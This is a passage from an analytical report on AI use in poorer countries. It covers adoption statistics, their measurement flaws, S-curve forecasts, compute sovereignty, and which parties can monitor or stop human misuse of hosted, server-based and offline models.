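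Traffic data are a poor way to compare the three options, however. They miss API use and models that companies run privately, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They also miss a mother who texts a question to PROMPTS, which runs on its own server, and a farmer who checks a leaf with Nuru offline, because neither visits an AI website.

### DeepSeek's users

People who switch from American models to DeepSeek can still use a hosted model. The company publishes its models' weights, but it also runs a free chatbot, which is what most ordinary users see. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) put DeepSeek's market share at 89 percent in China, 56 percent in Belarus, 49 percent in Cuba and 43 percent in Russia. Microsoft also estimated that DeepSeek use in Africa was two to four times as high as in other regions.

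Microsoft says DeepSeek is popular because it is free and needs no credit card, because American services are restricted in some countries, and because Chinese companies such as Huawei have promoted it in Africa. The restrictions best fit the countries at the top of the list. Russia and Belarus have nearly universal electricity, so a lack of power cannot explain DeepSeek's popularity there. Cuba has both long blackouts and American sanctions, and its figure cannot be used to separate their effects.

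In Africa, the need for a card and the price probably matter more than availability, since most countries there are on the American providers' lists of supported countries. The World Bank also notes that firms in developing countries may struggle to get foreign currency or to pay foreign providers by credit card. The African figure is rough, because Microsoft competes with DeepSeek and estimates usage from its own products' data, adjusted for differences in devices.

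### Power and compute against other causes

Rich countries with good networks can have many AI users without local AI chips, because they can use chips elsewhere. A 2023 census of cloud regions put Norway, Belgium and the United Arab Emirates in the "Compute Desert", its group of countries without AI chips. In late 2025 Microsoft ranked the Emirates first in the world, Norway third and Belgium thirteenth for the share of working-age people who use generative AI. The United States, with most of the world's AI compute, came 24th. People in Oslo and Chicago mostly use hosted models too, so hosted use in Nairobi is weak evidence that compute is scarce there. Judging by the district's costs, people may choose hosted models because renting is cheaper when use is light.

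The effect of electricity shortages is harder to test. About three-quarters of firms in sub-Saharan Africa report outages, according to the World Bank, yet chatbots have spread among Nigerian and Kenyan firms, probably because phones keep working during a blackout. When the World Bank asked firms why they did not use AI, the most common answers were lack of knowledge and cost. But each firm could choose only one reason, and the published results show only seven, none of which is electricity or internet access. The survey therefore cannot show that outages are unimportant.

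In a World Bank survey that included 24 governments of low-income and lower-middle-income countries, by contrast, the main obstacles to AI in front-line government services were a lack of skills, poor connectivity and poor support for local languages. This survey is probably a better guide to the district health service than the survey of firms.

The physical shortages are worst in rural areas. Nearly a third of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa lack reliable electricity, and more than two-thirds lack dependable internet, so at least a third must have reliable power but no dependable connection. An offline system has the clearest advantage in those schools and in similar clinics.

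Language also seems to affect AI use. *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (Misra, Zamir and colleagues, 2025) compared 147 countries and economies. In countries whose main language has little digital text, 9.9 percent of working-age people used AI, against 21.3 percent elsewhere. Adjusting for income, electricity, internet access and age reduced the gap to about 2 percentage points. Language thus seems to account for about a fifth of the raw gap, and other differences between the countries for most of the rest.

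Even that estimate is uncertain. Two of the four statistical methods gave a range that just included zero. The study also labelled each country by a single language. Benin and Chad count as high-resource, presumably because French is an official language, but Côte d'Ivoire counts as low-resource even though French is official there too. The study also does not report how much of the remaining gap comes from electricity and how much from income.

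In Microsoft's data, the share of South Koreans using AI rose from 25.9 to 30.7 percent between the first and second halves of 2025, the largest increase of any country, even though electricity and incomes there hardly changed. Microsoft attributes the rise partly to the models' better Korean, but also to government policy and a craze for cartoon-style images. On a Korean university entrance test, GPT-3.5 scored 16, GPT-4o 75 and GPT-5 100.

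Knowledge also affects AI use, and the evidence for this is closer to experimental. According to the World Bank, workshops on how other firms used AI raised the number of uses per firm by 44 percent in an accelerator programme for start-ups, without any improvement to the grid. Start-ups in an accelerator are unusually keen, though, so a shop in a small town might respond less.

Most other studies cannot separate the effects of different factors. In *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?*, Liu and Wang (2024) found that use rises with income, digital infrastructure, English and education, but these tend to occur in the same countries. An International Monetary Fund paper, covered in Reuters' *AI could lift Sub-Saharan Africa economy 4% if power, internet improve* (2026), gives one estimate for the combined economic effect of better electricity, internet and skills.

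### Outages and new cables as natural experiments

A better test would use a change in power or connectivity unrelated to local demand for AI. Economists have used this approach to study the internet. Hjort and Poulsen (2017), in *The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa*, compared places connected to newly arrived undersea cables with places that were not, across 12 countries, and found large gains in employment. A later re-analysis found that the results largely disappeared after corrections to the survey locations and the satellite data, which shows how fragile such designs can be. Cariolle, Houngbonon and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Submarine Cables on Internet Access Price*, estimated that doubling a country's cable capacity cuts internet prices by 30 to 50 percent. Cheaper internet should bring in more AI users, but the study did not measure AI use.

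There seems to be no published study of this kind on AI use itself. Rotating load-shedding would suit such a study, because utilities often schedule each area's outages in advance. A researcher with hourly records from a chatbot company could compare neighbouring areas with and without power on the same evening to see how much an outage reduces use that day. Finding out whether years of outages lead clinics to buy offline devices would take longer and also require purchase records.

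Shortages can create a need for offline AI when it is too late to install it. In March 2024, cable failures cut off almost all connectivity in Côte d'Ivoire, so only people who had already downloaded a model could have switched to an offline one.

### How common offline AI is

Offline language models are still mostly at the pilot stage. HelpMum and GSMA have published tests but no figures for regular use, while PROMPTS and Rori, which both need a network, already have many users.

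Narrow offline AI is much more widespread. Phones have long used small models to predict the next word on the keyboard, and many people download language packs for offline translation. People adopted these tools because they came with the phone or in a free app, and users don't have to choose or maintain a model. An offline health assistant would spread more easily if a phone maker or health ministry installed it in the same way.

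More people may run language models offline than the published projects suggest. Hobbyists and developers download open-weight models privately, and offline use does not appear in web traffic. Download counts are not a reliable measure of users either, because one person may download a model ten times and another may copy it from a friend's memory card.

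## What scarcity means for forecasts of global AI use

Forecasters need a starting figure, but no published count includes everyone who uses AI. Every few months, Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 in each of 147 economies who used a generative AI product in a given period. It also publishes separate averages for the Global North (rich industrial countries) and the Global South (the rest).

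### A widening gap and a steady ratio

The figures up to March 2026 come from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). Those for the latest quarter come from a September 2026 article by the Thai newswire InfoQuest about Microsoft's next report. The ratio is the North's share divided by the South's.

| Period | North | South | World | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
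| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 15.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 16.3% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 17.8% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 18.8% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

AI use grew by about 25% in both regions over the year. The same relative growth adds more percentage points where use is already higher, so the gap in points grew, which Microsoft calls a widening divide. The ratio between the regions has hardly changed, and rounding alone could explain its dip in the latest quarter.

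The gap between the North and the South grew by 2.8 points in a year. Extending that growth in a straight line gives a pessimistic forecast of about 24 points by mid-2030. The steady ratio between the South's level of use and the North's is compatible with two different futures. The South may be following the North's path with a delay. At its current growth rate, it would reach the North's present level in under three years, and the gap would close once the North ran out of new users. Or the South may be heading for a permanently lower level, a little over half of the North's, and the gap would never close.

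Together, the world and regional averages imply that the North has only about a fifth of the world's working-age people, so about two-thirds of AI users already live in the South. Microsoft must be counting China as part of the South, since the North would otherwise be much larger. The Southern average is therefore a poor guide to Kenya, where *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the technical paper behind the series, put the share using AI at 7.8 percent in mid-2025.

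### Forecasting with an S-curve

New technologies usually spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as few people are left to join. Forecasters often describe this with a logistic curve, or S-curve:

share using AI at time t = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t0)))

K is the ceiling, the share of people who will ever use the technology. r sets the speed of growth, and t0 is when use reaches half the ceiling. The growth rate is r × (1 − share using AI ÷ K), so the ceiling does little to slow growth until use is a fair fraction of K.

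Suppose that 2 percent of people in each of two countries use AI in year 0 and that r is 0.6 a year in both. The ceiling is 40 percent in one country, because many people there have no power or network, and 80 percent in the other.

| Year | Ceiling of 40% | Ceiling of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 3.5% | 3.6% |
| 2 | 5.9% | 6.3% |
| 3 | 9.7% | 10.7% |
| 4 | 14.7% | 17.6% |
| 6 | 26.3% | 38.7% |
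| 10 | 38.2% | 72.9% |

After three years, the two countries are one point apart, which is probably within the error of most estimates of AI use. After ten years, one has nearly twice as many users as the other. Someone who fitted a curve to the first three years could not tell the two countries apart.

The same mathematics explains why the steady ratio between North and South is so hard to interpret. Well below the ceiling, an S-curve is close to plain exponential growth, and the ratio is roughly:

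North ÷ South ≈ (North's ceiling ÷ South's ceiling) × e^(r × South's delay in years)

If r is 0.23, about the North's recent growth rate, a 2.5-year delay in the South with equal ceilings gives a North-to-South ratio of 1.78. Ceilings of 80 percent in the North and 45 percent in the South give the same ratio with no delay. The data so far cannot distinguish a delay from a lower ceiling, so a forecaster has to estimate the ceiling from other evidence, such as how many people have electricity and an internet connection.

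### Two views of how far AI will spread

The World Bank makes the optimistic case by comparing AI with earlier technologies. High-income countries began using the steam engine about 80 years before lower-income countries adopted it widely. The lag was about 40 years for electricity and 20 for computers and the internet. When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, more than 70 percent of its traffic came from the United States, but within six months middle-income countries accounted for half.

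This comparison mixes two kinds of measure. The historical lags are the time it took for a technology to be widely used, while the ChatGPT figure is a share of visits at a time when few people anywhere used it. Middle-income countries have about three-quarters of the world's people, so with half the traffic they made less than a quarter as many visits per person as rich countries. According to the World Bank, nearly 25 percent of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT by April 2025, compared with 5.8 percent in upper-middle-income, 4.7 percent in lower-middle-income and 0.7 percent in low-income countries. AI reached poorer countries very quickly, but these figures do not yet show that it spreads widely there any faster than the internet did.

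The pessimistic case is that nearly four billion people, about half the world, lack the basics needed to use AI, according to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*. Microsoft's figures for the first quarter of 2026 help identify them.

| Share of people who have | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 98.1% | 88.9% |
| Internet access | 90.1% | 65.7% |
| Basic digital skills | 70.1% | 48.2% |
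| Used generative AI (ages 15 to 64) | 27.5% | 15.4% |

Weighting the two regions by population gives about 3.9 billion people without basic digital skills, which is probably the group the four-billion figure counts. Roughly 0.8 billion of them have no electricity, another 1.6 billion have electricity but no internet, and the remaining 1.5 billion are online but lack the skills. A lack of skills is a weaker barrier than a lack of power or a signal, because people can ask questions by voice message without knowing how to use a spreadsheet or a search engine. The figure therefore overstates how many people physical shortages exclude. But it also counts people with only four hours of power a day, or too little money for data, as having the basics.

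The same table allows a rough estimate of how much each shortage contributes to the gap. If the South had the North's internet access and its internet users were as likely to use AI as they are now, its share would rise from 15.4 to about 21 percent, closing nearly half of the 12.1-point gap. By the same proportional method, raising only electricity connections to the Northern level would narrow the gap by less than 2 points, because people without electricity are a small part of the South's population, though they are a majority in some African countries.

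The World Bank's evidence is mostly about how quickly AI spreads among people who already had electricity and internet access, while Microsoft's figure is about how many people can adopt it. The two cases therefore conflict less than they seem to, since AI could spread very quickly among connected people and then stall.

### Forecasts for the South with three ceilings

In the United Arab Emirates, where almost everyone is online, 73.3 percent of working-age people used AI in the second quarter of 2026, the highest share in the world. If internet users elsewhere eventually used AI at the same rate, the share in the Global South would reach about 48 percent at its present level of internet access (65.7 percent), or about 66 percent at the Global North's level. The difference is roughly three-quarters of a billion working-age people.

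The next table shows S-curves fitted to the South's figures for each of these ceilings and for a much lower one of 30 percent, which could apply if cost, language or lack of interest kept many connected people from using AI. Every curve passes through 13.1 percent in June 2025 and 16.2 percent in June 2026. This assumes that Microsoft's figures describe the end of each period.

| Ceiling | Speed r | December 2025 | March 2026 | June 2030 | June 2035 |
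|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.42 | 14.6% | 15.4% | 26% | 29% |
| 48% | 0.31 | 14.6% | 15.4% | 30% | 43% |
| 66% | 0.27 | 14.6% | 15.4% | 32% | 52% |
| Microsoft's figure | | 14.1% | 15.4% | | |

Between the two fitted points, the three curves stay within a tenth of a point of each other, while Microsoft's December figure lies half a point below all of them. The noise in the data is several times larger than the differences needed to identify the ceiling. Letting r vary makes the ceiling even harder to identify than in the earlier example, because a lower ceiling with a higher speed produces almost the same early path.

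Internet access makes little difference to the forecast for 2030. The curves with ceilings of 48 and 66 percent are only 2 points apart by then, though the gap grows to about 10 points by 2035. A forecaster with a five-year horizon can therefore nearly ignore connectivity, provided that connected people keep adopting AI, but over ten years or more it matters a great deal. If "wide" adoption means half of working-age people, only one of the three curves ever reaches it. The curve with the 66 percent ceiling gets there in 2034, about twelve years after ChatGPT came out, compared with a 20-year lag for the internet.

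Ceilings can also move, and past guesses about them have quickly gone out of date. Misra and colleagues noticed that most rich countries clustered between 25 and 45 percent in mid-2025 and suggested that this might be a limit under current conditions. A year later, Ireland, France and Norway were all close to 50 percent. In the South, the ceiling will rise as more people get online, or as more services work over ordinary phone calls, which need no internet access.

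### Whether connected people in poor countries use AI

These ceilings assume that people use AI at similar rates once they are online. The main evidence comes from Misra and colleagues, who took the 15 countries with the lowest internet access among those with enough data and divided the share of people using AI by the share online. On average, 23 percent of internet users in these countries used AI, compared with 20 percent in the others. In Zambia, 12 percent of all working-age people used AI, compared with 34 percent of those online. In Pakistan, the shares were 10 and 33 percent. They concluded that the main barrier is access rather than a lack of demand.

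The World Bank's figure of 0.7 percent for low-income countries suggests the opposite, and it also covers only internet users. It measures use of ChatGPT alone, while Microsoft's figure covers 19 tools, and web traffic probably misses much of what people do in phone apps. But these differences seem too small to explain such a wide gap.

Microsoft's method is probably part of the explanation, because dividing by a small number magnifies any error. If 29 percent of people are online, an estimate that is 3 points too high for the whole population becomes 10 points too high for internet users. In one of the extreme cases in the paper's full table, 55 percent of internet users in Burundi supposedly use AI, more than in Norway. Microsoft has too little data on Burundi to estimate its use directly, so it gives the country the average for East Africa and then divides by Burundi's own, much lower,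 internet access. The researchers left such countries out of their group of 15, but the countries in the group have a milder form of the same problem.

The true figure for the poorest countries probably lies between the two measures. If it is closer to the World Bank's, new connections will add far fewer AI users than the 66 percent ceiling implies. Misra and colleagues themselves warn that people who come online later may have weaker digital skills than current users.

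### How Microsoft builds its estimate

Microsoft starts from records that Windows computers send back to the company, which include visits to AI websites. It then scales these up to the whole population:

AI user share = share of Windows users who use AI × share of people with a computer × mobile scaling factor

Each step introduces errors, and they do not all push the same way.

When Microsoft estimates the share of Windows users who use AI, it leaves out anyone whose total computer use that month was under 90 minutes. These light users rarely visit AI sites, so excluding them raises the estimate, probably most in places where people share computers or use them only occasionally.

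Many Europeans refuse to send data to Microsoft. Where fewer people than average agree, the company mixes the country's figure with the world average:

adjusted share = own share × (opt-in rate ÷ average opt-in rate) + world share × (1 − opt-in rate ÷ average opt-in rate)

A country where half of Windows users use AI has an adjusted share of 35 percent if the world average is 20 percent and the country's opt-in rate is half the average. This adjustment lowers the figures for countries with heavy use, many of them European, so the gap between North and South looks smaller than it is.

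Microsoft ranks countries by computers per working-age person, converts the result to a scale, and sets a floor of 0.1 so that countries with hardly any computers do not get implausibly low estimates of AI use. Suppose that in a poor country 40 percent of Windows users use AI, phones carry twice as much web traffic as computers, and only 2 percent of people have a computer. The final estimate is about 12 percent with the floor, but about 2 percent if the calculation uses the actual share of people with computers. For the poorest countries, the floor can therefore affect the estimate more than people's behavior there does.

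The mobile factor assumes that AI use is split between phones and computers in the same way as all web traffic, and that people who have only a phone use AI at the same rate as those who have a computer. In a country like Kenya, computer owners are likely to be richer and better educated, so the second assumption probably raises the estimate. Microsoft also replaces very high phone ratios with a regional average, which lowers the estimate in places where nearly everyone goes online by phone. Adding phone and computer users counts some people twice, which Misra and colleagues acknowledge slightly raises the total.

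The 19 tools on the list are all hosted, so Microsoft's data, like web traffic data, miss messaging services such as Rori and offline apps such as Nuru. These omissions lower the estimate, especially for the South, because such services are aimed at people there. The effect is probably still small. Ten million people who used only offline AI would add about a quarter of a percentage point to the South's share, and there is no sign yet of nearly that many.

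Data from Russia, Iran and parts of China are thin, so estimates for these places could be too high or too low. China matters most because it has nearly a quarter of the South's working-age people. The share of them using AI rose from 8 to 20 percent after DeepSeek released a new model in January 2025. A rise of that size adds almost 3 points to the Southern average without any change in electricity or connectivity, and no S-curve fitted beforehand would have predicted it.

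Together, the errors probably overstate AI use in the poorest countries and slightly understate it in the richest, so the gap in points is likely to be wider than Microsoft reports. Growth rates should be more reliable than levels, since the computer count and the mobile factor change slowly and affect each year's figure in about the same way. But Microsoft measures growth only among Windows users. If millions of people in Nigeria began using AI only on their phones, Microsoft's figures would rise only if more Nigerians with computers also began using it.

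### Growth forecasts and the depth of use

Forecasts of economic growth share this uncertainty, because AI can raise output only where people use it. If adoption and exposure (the share of work that AI can do or help with) stay at current levels, the World Bank expects AI to raise productivity much less in emerging and developing economies than in advanced ones. Generative AI could automate about 4.5 percent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries and assist in another 16.2 percent. In high-income countries, it could automate 14.2 percent.

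A simple calculation shows how the forecast depends on adoption:

productivity gain ≈ exposed share of work × share of that work in which people use AI × saving per task

If we assume that AI saves a quarter of the cost of each task and that people use it in exposed work at the same rate as in the general population, the gain at today's 16.2 percent usage rate is about 0.8 percent. With the 2035 shares in the table of ceilings, the gain would be 1.5, 2.2 or 2.7 percent, so the choice of ceiling alone can nearly double the forecast. The real gain could be larger if AI creates new kinds of work, but it will probably arrive late. The World Bank notes that factories had to redesign their layouts before electric power made them much more productive.

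The calculation also counts all users equally. Microsoft counts a person who asked a chatbot one question in a quarter the same as a programmer whose agents work all day. This does not distort the headcount, but it makes the headcount a poor measure of economic effect. Firm surveys suggest that use is shallower in poorer countries, particularly among larger companies, so the gap between rich and poor countries is probably wider in what people get from AI than in how many use it.

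Shortages of computing power mostly limit this deeper use. Because chips, turbines and grid connections are scarce, data centres are unlikely to use much more than the 950 terawatt-hours that the IEA expects for 2030. If another billion people each asked ten short questions a day, they would need about 1.2 terawatt-hours a year, at Bahi's estimate of 0.34 watt-hours per answer. If each ran one coding-agent task a day, they would need about 55 terawatt-hours a year. Data centres could therefore serve nearly everyone who gets a phone and a signal, as long as most of them ask short questions. If capacity runs short, higher prices and tighter limits on the heavier uses would affect users in poor countries most.

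Some growth forecasts assume that these barriers will be removed. According to Reuters, the International Monetary Fund has estimated that AI could raise sub-Saharan Africa's output by 4 percent if power and internet access improve. Under the simple formula's assumptions, that gain would require people to use AI in more than three-quarters of exposed work, a higher rate than the United Arab Emirates has reached across its whole population. The Fund's model may well allow for larger savings or wider effects. Even so, its forecast depends at least as much on how fast African countries can build power lines and mobile networks as on how good AI becomes.

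## Who can see and stop AI use under each option

The choice between a hosted model, a local server and an offline device also affects who can notice misuse and respond to it. Oversight can mean four powers: observing what people ask and what the model answers, identifying the user, changing the system, and stopping it. The *oversight reach* of a company or government is the set of AI uses over which it has at least one of these powers.

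Besides the user, five parties might have them. The developer trained the model, the cloud company owns the servers it runs on, and the deployer offers the system to users, as the health service with 20 clinics does. The other two are the governments of the place where people use the system and of the provider's home country. The table shows what each party could do in a typical case, though laws and contracts vary.

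| | Hosted model | District server | Offline device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | All four powers | None | None |
| Cloud company | Can stop the service; knows which companies rent its chips, but normally not what users type | None | None |
| Deployer | Can observe and identify its own users, switch models and close its own service | All four powers | Can observe and identify users once the device synchronises, change the system at the next update, and stop it by collecting the device |
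| Government of the place of use | Can block the service or give orders to the deployer; sees only what others hand over | All four, through orders to the deployer | The deployer's powers, if it knows the device exists |
| Government of the provider | Can demand records and order a cut-off | None over a copy already downloaded | None over a copy already downloaded |

When one company hosts another's open-weight model, the host has the powers listed in the developer's row. When a person downloads a model for private use, there is no deployer, so nobody else has any of the four powers.

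Even a provider with all four powers can identify only the account, which several people may share. If the 20 clinics send their questions through one API account, the provider sees a single customer, and only the health service can find out which nurse asked what.

### What providers of hosted models record

Providers run *classifiers*, programs that score text for signs of misuse, and keep records that staff can examine later. By default, OpenAI keeps API monitoring logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or the company needs them to prevent harm. The logs can include prompts, answers and classifier results. If Anthropic's automated systems flag a chat from a consumer or an organisation as breaking its rules, the company can keep the text for up to two years and the classifier scores for up to seven years.

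Some business customers get an exemption called *zero data retention*, under which the provider does not store their content. A hospital has good reasons to want this, but the provider then has no text to examine if a warning arrives a week later. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic requires businesses that use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to let it store their content for 30 days.

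OpenAI is trying a different approach called Private Safety Processing. Its software looks for patterns of misuse across related requests and sends the company a narrow safety signal without the customer's content. OpenAI planned to start introducing the system in September 2026. The company still keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse, because American law requires it to report them. If the system works, hospitals could have both privacy and some monitoring, but staff who see only a signal will find it harder to tell a real threat from a false alarm.

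### A scam network in Cambodia

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes how the company banned a network of ChatGPT accounts that very likely originated in Cambodia. The users invented dating profiles and investment experts, translated messages to their targets, and made images of forged passports and legal notices. Some posed as police officers and demanded payment of fictitious fines.

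The accounts also contained signs of forced labour. Users kept records of workers' debts and salary deductions, and some conversations mentioned escape attempts. OpenAI could not establish what happened to any particular worker. It estimated from the scammers' messages that the network might have been in contact with hundreds of targets, but could not verify their losses.

OpenAI used all four powers to some extent. It read the conversations, traced the accounts to a probable location near the border town of Poipet, banned them, and made it harder for the same people to return. But the investigation began with a lead from WhatsApp, so without it, OpenAI's own monitoring might have missed the network or caught it later.

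Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes a similar process and says the company also finds misuse through outside partners and public sources. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in seven areas, including fraud, surveillance and cyberattacks. The company calls them its most notable and novel cases, not typical ones. Such reports show that providers can stop some serious misuse, but they don't show what share providers miss.

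### The government where the harm happens

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes another scam network run from Cambodia, which used a fake dating agency to target young men in Indonesia. Indonesian police cannot search the logs of OpenAI, an American company, so they would normally learn of such a scheme only from a victim or someone with access to the evidence.

Providers largely decide whom to tell. OpenAI passed information about the first network to industry partners and unnamed "relevant authorities". Anthropic shares intelligence with authorities "where appropriate". Either company may well have informed the right police force, but the public has no way to check, and a government that heard nothing would not know to ask.

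A government can still stop a service without seeing any conversations. In January 2026 the Philippines blocked Grok, the chatbot of the American company xAI, because of its links to sexually explicit images made without people's consent. According to the World Bank, it lifted the ban five days later, after xAI had added safeguards. The ban led xAI to change its system. The harm was public, which probably helped the government act. Bad medical advice in a private chat would be much harder for a regulator to discover.

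Companies with little to lose in a country can resist its regulators. Italy's data protection regulator fined the American facial-recognition company Clearview AI €20 million in 2022. The regulator has not collected the money, and Clearview has not deleted the data. When a Nigerian tribunal upheld a $220 million fine against Meta in 2025, Meta said it might leave the country.

Regulators have more success controlling organisations on their own territory. In 2023, Kenya's data protection commissioner suspended Worldcoin, which was scanning people's irises, and Senegal's regulator refused to let a company monitor its employees with facial recognition. So a government that cannot influence a foreign developer may still be able to control the local bank or clinic that uses the developer's model.

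### Why a local data centre does not settle control

Governments often expect to gain control over AI by having data centres built on their territory. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 775 existing and planned data-centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States and recorded the nationality of each *operator*, the company that runs the site or provides cloud services from it. American companies operated 18 percent of the projects, but those projects made up 48 percent of total investment value, which the researchers used as a stand-in for computing capacity. Among projects reported to involve AI, the American share of investment value was 56 percent.

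Local companies operated only 11 percent of the value, but the researchers could not identify an operator for another 36 percent, so the local share could be much higher. They also state that foreign companies operated about 53 percent, but that figure seems to include Chinese companies' data centres in China. Without them, the foreign share is about 49 percent.

The sample may favour large foreign companies. The researchers began by asking an AI search tool whether each country had any "sovereign compute projects", and the question mentioned partnerships with large companies. They also counted planned projects, so a site like Olkaria could add a billion dollars to the American total even if it never opens.

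Richardson and colleagues then estimated the share of the world's compute over which the United States could claim legal authority, either because it is on American soil or because an American company runs it:

54% + (46% × 48%) = 76%

The 54 percent figure counts only the giant cloud companies' data centres. Using the IEA's figure for all data centres, 46 percent, lowers the estimate to 72 percent. If China's quarter of world capacity is beyond American authority, as seems likely, the estimate falls to about 60 percent. The high estimate holds up better for AI chips. Epoch AI puts 72 percent of AI compute in the United States and 10 percent in China, and adding 56 percent of the remaining 18 percent gives about 82 percent.

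*人工智能计算主权* ("AI compute sovereignty"), by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, separates three levels of control: where the data centre is, the nationality of its owner, and the nationality of the company that supplies its chips. A country can have a data centre on its territory whose owner and chip supplier are both foreign. ITPro reported that of the 33 countries where the Oxford team found AI chips for rent, only the United States, China and a handful of European countries had data centres run by domestic companies. Most of the chips come from Nvidia. Richardson and colleagues found American-designed GPUs in every AI project for which they had information about the chips.

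The host country, the cloud company's government and the chip supplier have different powers over a data centre. If Microsoft and G42 had built the data centre at Olkaria, Kenya could have inspected the building, cut off its electricity or taken the operator to a Kenyan court. But Microsoft would have run the cloud service and held the customers' accounts, so the American government could have demanded records from it or ordered it to stop serving a customer. The chip supplier could have refused to sell replacements, but it would not ordinarily have known what the installed chips were computing.

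American law already allows such demands. *Weaponised interdependence in a bipolar world* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2025) cites the Cloud Act of 2018 and a foreign-surveillance law, which can give American authorities access to data held by American companies in any country. China's National Intelligence Law probably has a similar effect. But a legal claim does not guarantee control. Richardson and colleagues note that several governments may claim authority over the same data centre, and that the outcome depends on their power to enforce the claim and on whether the company cooperates.

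Smaller countries have some choice about which foreign power they depend on. Lehdonvirta and colleagues found that countries were much less likely to host American or Chinese cloud data centres if they had a history of conflict with that power. Hosting both might protect a country against an order from either government, but Richardson and colleagues found a mix of American and Chinese operators in only five countries, including Kenya.

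Cloud and chip companies now sell "AI sovereignty" products to governments that worry about this. A brief from Stanford HAI, Stanford University's AI institute, examined offers from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI. It found that they can increase domestic control over computing and data but often rearrange a country's dependence on foreign companies. A buyer should therefore ask who could read the logs and who could switch the service off, since the data center's location doesn't settle either question.

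### Downloaded models

The developer of an open-weight model receives no record of what people ask the copies they download. If it discovers a dangerous error, it can publish a corrected version and take the old one off its website, but existing copies will keep making the error until their owners replace them. Anyone who has the model's parameters can remove its built-in safeguards.

If the model runs on a district server, the health service takes over the developer's role. It can log every question, replace the model for all 20 clinics in one evening, and switch it off. In one respect it has more control than with a hosted model, because no provider can change the model without asking. But OpenAI and Anthropic employ people to look for misuse, while a district may have one technician with other duties, and misuse could go unnoticed if nobody reads the logs.

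With offline devices, the health service can see and stop AI use only after a delay. It learns about a wrong answer only when the device synchronises, and it can stop a device that never reconnects only by sending someone to fetch it.

Misuse of a downloaded model still leaves traces elsewhere. A scammer who writes messages with a private copy has to send them through a phone network or an app and collect the money through a bank. WhatsApp could still notice the messages and close the accounts. However, no AI company would have a record of the scammers' preparations to search when WhatsApp passed on a lead. OpenAI found the signs of forced labour in such a record.

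### Does restricting access push AI use out of sight?

Developers cannot oversee models once people download them, so some people want to restrict their release. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that this could weaken oversight further. Most countries cannot train or host leading models, so open-weight models are one of their main routes to AI that they control. If governments restrict these models without offering an alternative, Gomes expects that people will use AI secretly, countries will depend more on foreign clouds, and demand will move to providers that Western rules do not cover. AI use would then shift from places that someone can at least partly audit to places that hardly anyone monitors.

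The displacement argument has a gap for downloaded models, because nobody was monitoring their users. If those users lose access and switch to a foreign hosted model, they lose independence, which Gomes rightly counts as a harm, but oversight increases because a provider can see more of what they do. The argument works better against restrictions on hosted models, where users leave a provider that was keeping logs.

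His evidence comes from several different kinds of restriction:

| Evidence | What it supports | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| American authorities broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025 | People evade controls on chips | Any sign that users moved from monitored to unmonitored models |
| In a 2025 Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 percent of organisations suspected or had evidence that staff used banned public AI tools | Workplace bans often fail | A comparison with organisations that had no ban |
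| The website Hugging Face hosted over two million public models by 2025, and free programs run them on ordinary computers | Substitutes are easy to find | Any link to restrictions, since people could download these models legally |

The Gartner result is the closest to what Gomes describes, but the banned tools were public services such as chatbots, so the providers could still see the use that employers could not. The smuggling case also counts partly against him, because investigators found the network. At $40,000 for each GPU and its share of the server, $160 million would buy about 4,000 GPUs, far fewer than Epoch AI's lowest estimate of 290,000 smuggled to China. Evasion is clearly common, but China still has only about a tenth of the world's AI compute, so the controls seem to have had a large effect.

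DeepSeek's popularity in Russia and Belarus, where American services are hard to get, is better evidence for displacement than anything in the table. Even there, most people probably use the company's hosted chatbot, so a Chinese company now logs their conversations and American companies can't see them.

The case for restriction rests on two further points. A developer can withdraw a hosted model, as Anthropic did in June 2026, but nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded, so a mistaken release is permanent and a mistaken restriction is not. And many would-be misusers will give up or settle for something weaker. Whether a restriction on a hosted model reduces harm depends on how many switch and how good the substitute is. It does so if:

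share who switch × harm possible with the substitute < share of harm that monitoring missed

Suppose a restriction leads 60 percent of misusers to switch to an unmonitored model that lets them do 80 percent as much harm. They then do 48 percent of the harm that all misusers would have done on the original model without monitoring. If monitoring had been preventing 30 percent of that harm, 70 percent was still occurring, so the restriction reduces harm even though more of the remaining misuse is out of sight. If monitoring had been preventing 60 percent, only 40 percent was still occurring, so the restriction increases harm. These figures are invented, and nobody has published real ones. The calculation also leaves out honest users who lose the service, and they are surely the large majority.

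The effect of a restriction probably differs by task. Even weak models can write and translate scam messages, so scammers would have many substitutes and a restriction would achieve little. The substitutes are weaker for serious cyberattacks, as Kimi K3's poor results in the British and American government test suggest. Restricting the strongest models therefore makes more sense than restricting small ones, which are also the models poor countries need most.

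Gomes accepts some of this. He does not claim that restrictions always fail, and he thinks that one combined with a monitored, subsidised alternative would keep more people where someone can audit their use. That seems right, and it is a more modest claim than his paper's subtitle suggests. (His own preferred remedy is to build checks into the chips.)

### Regulators' money and skills

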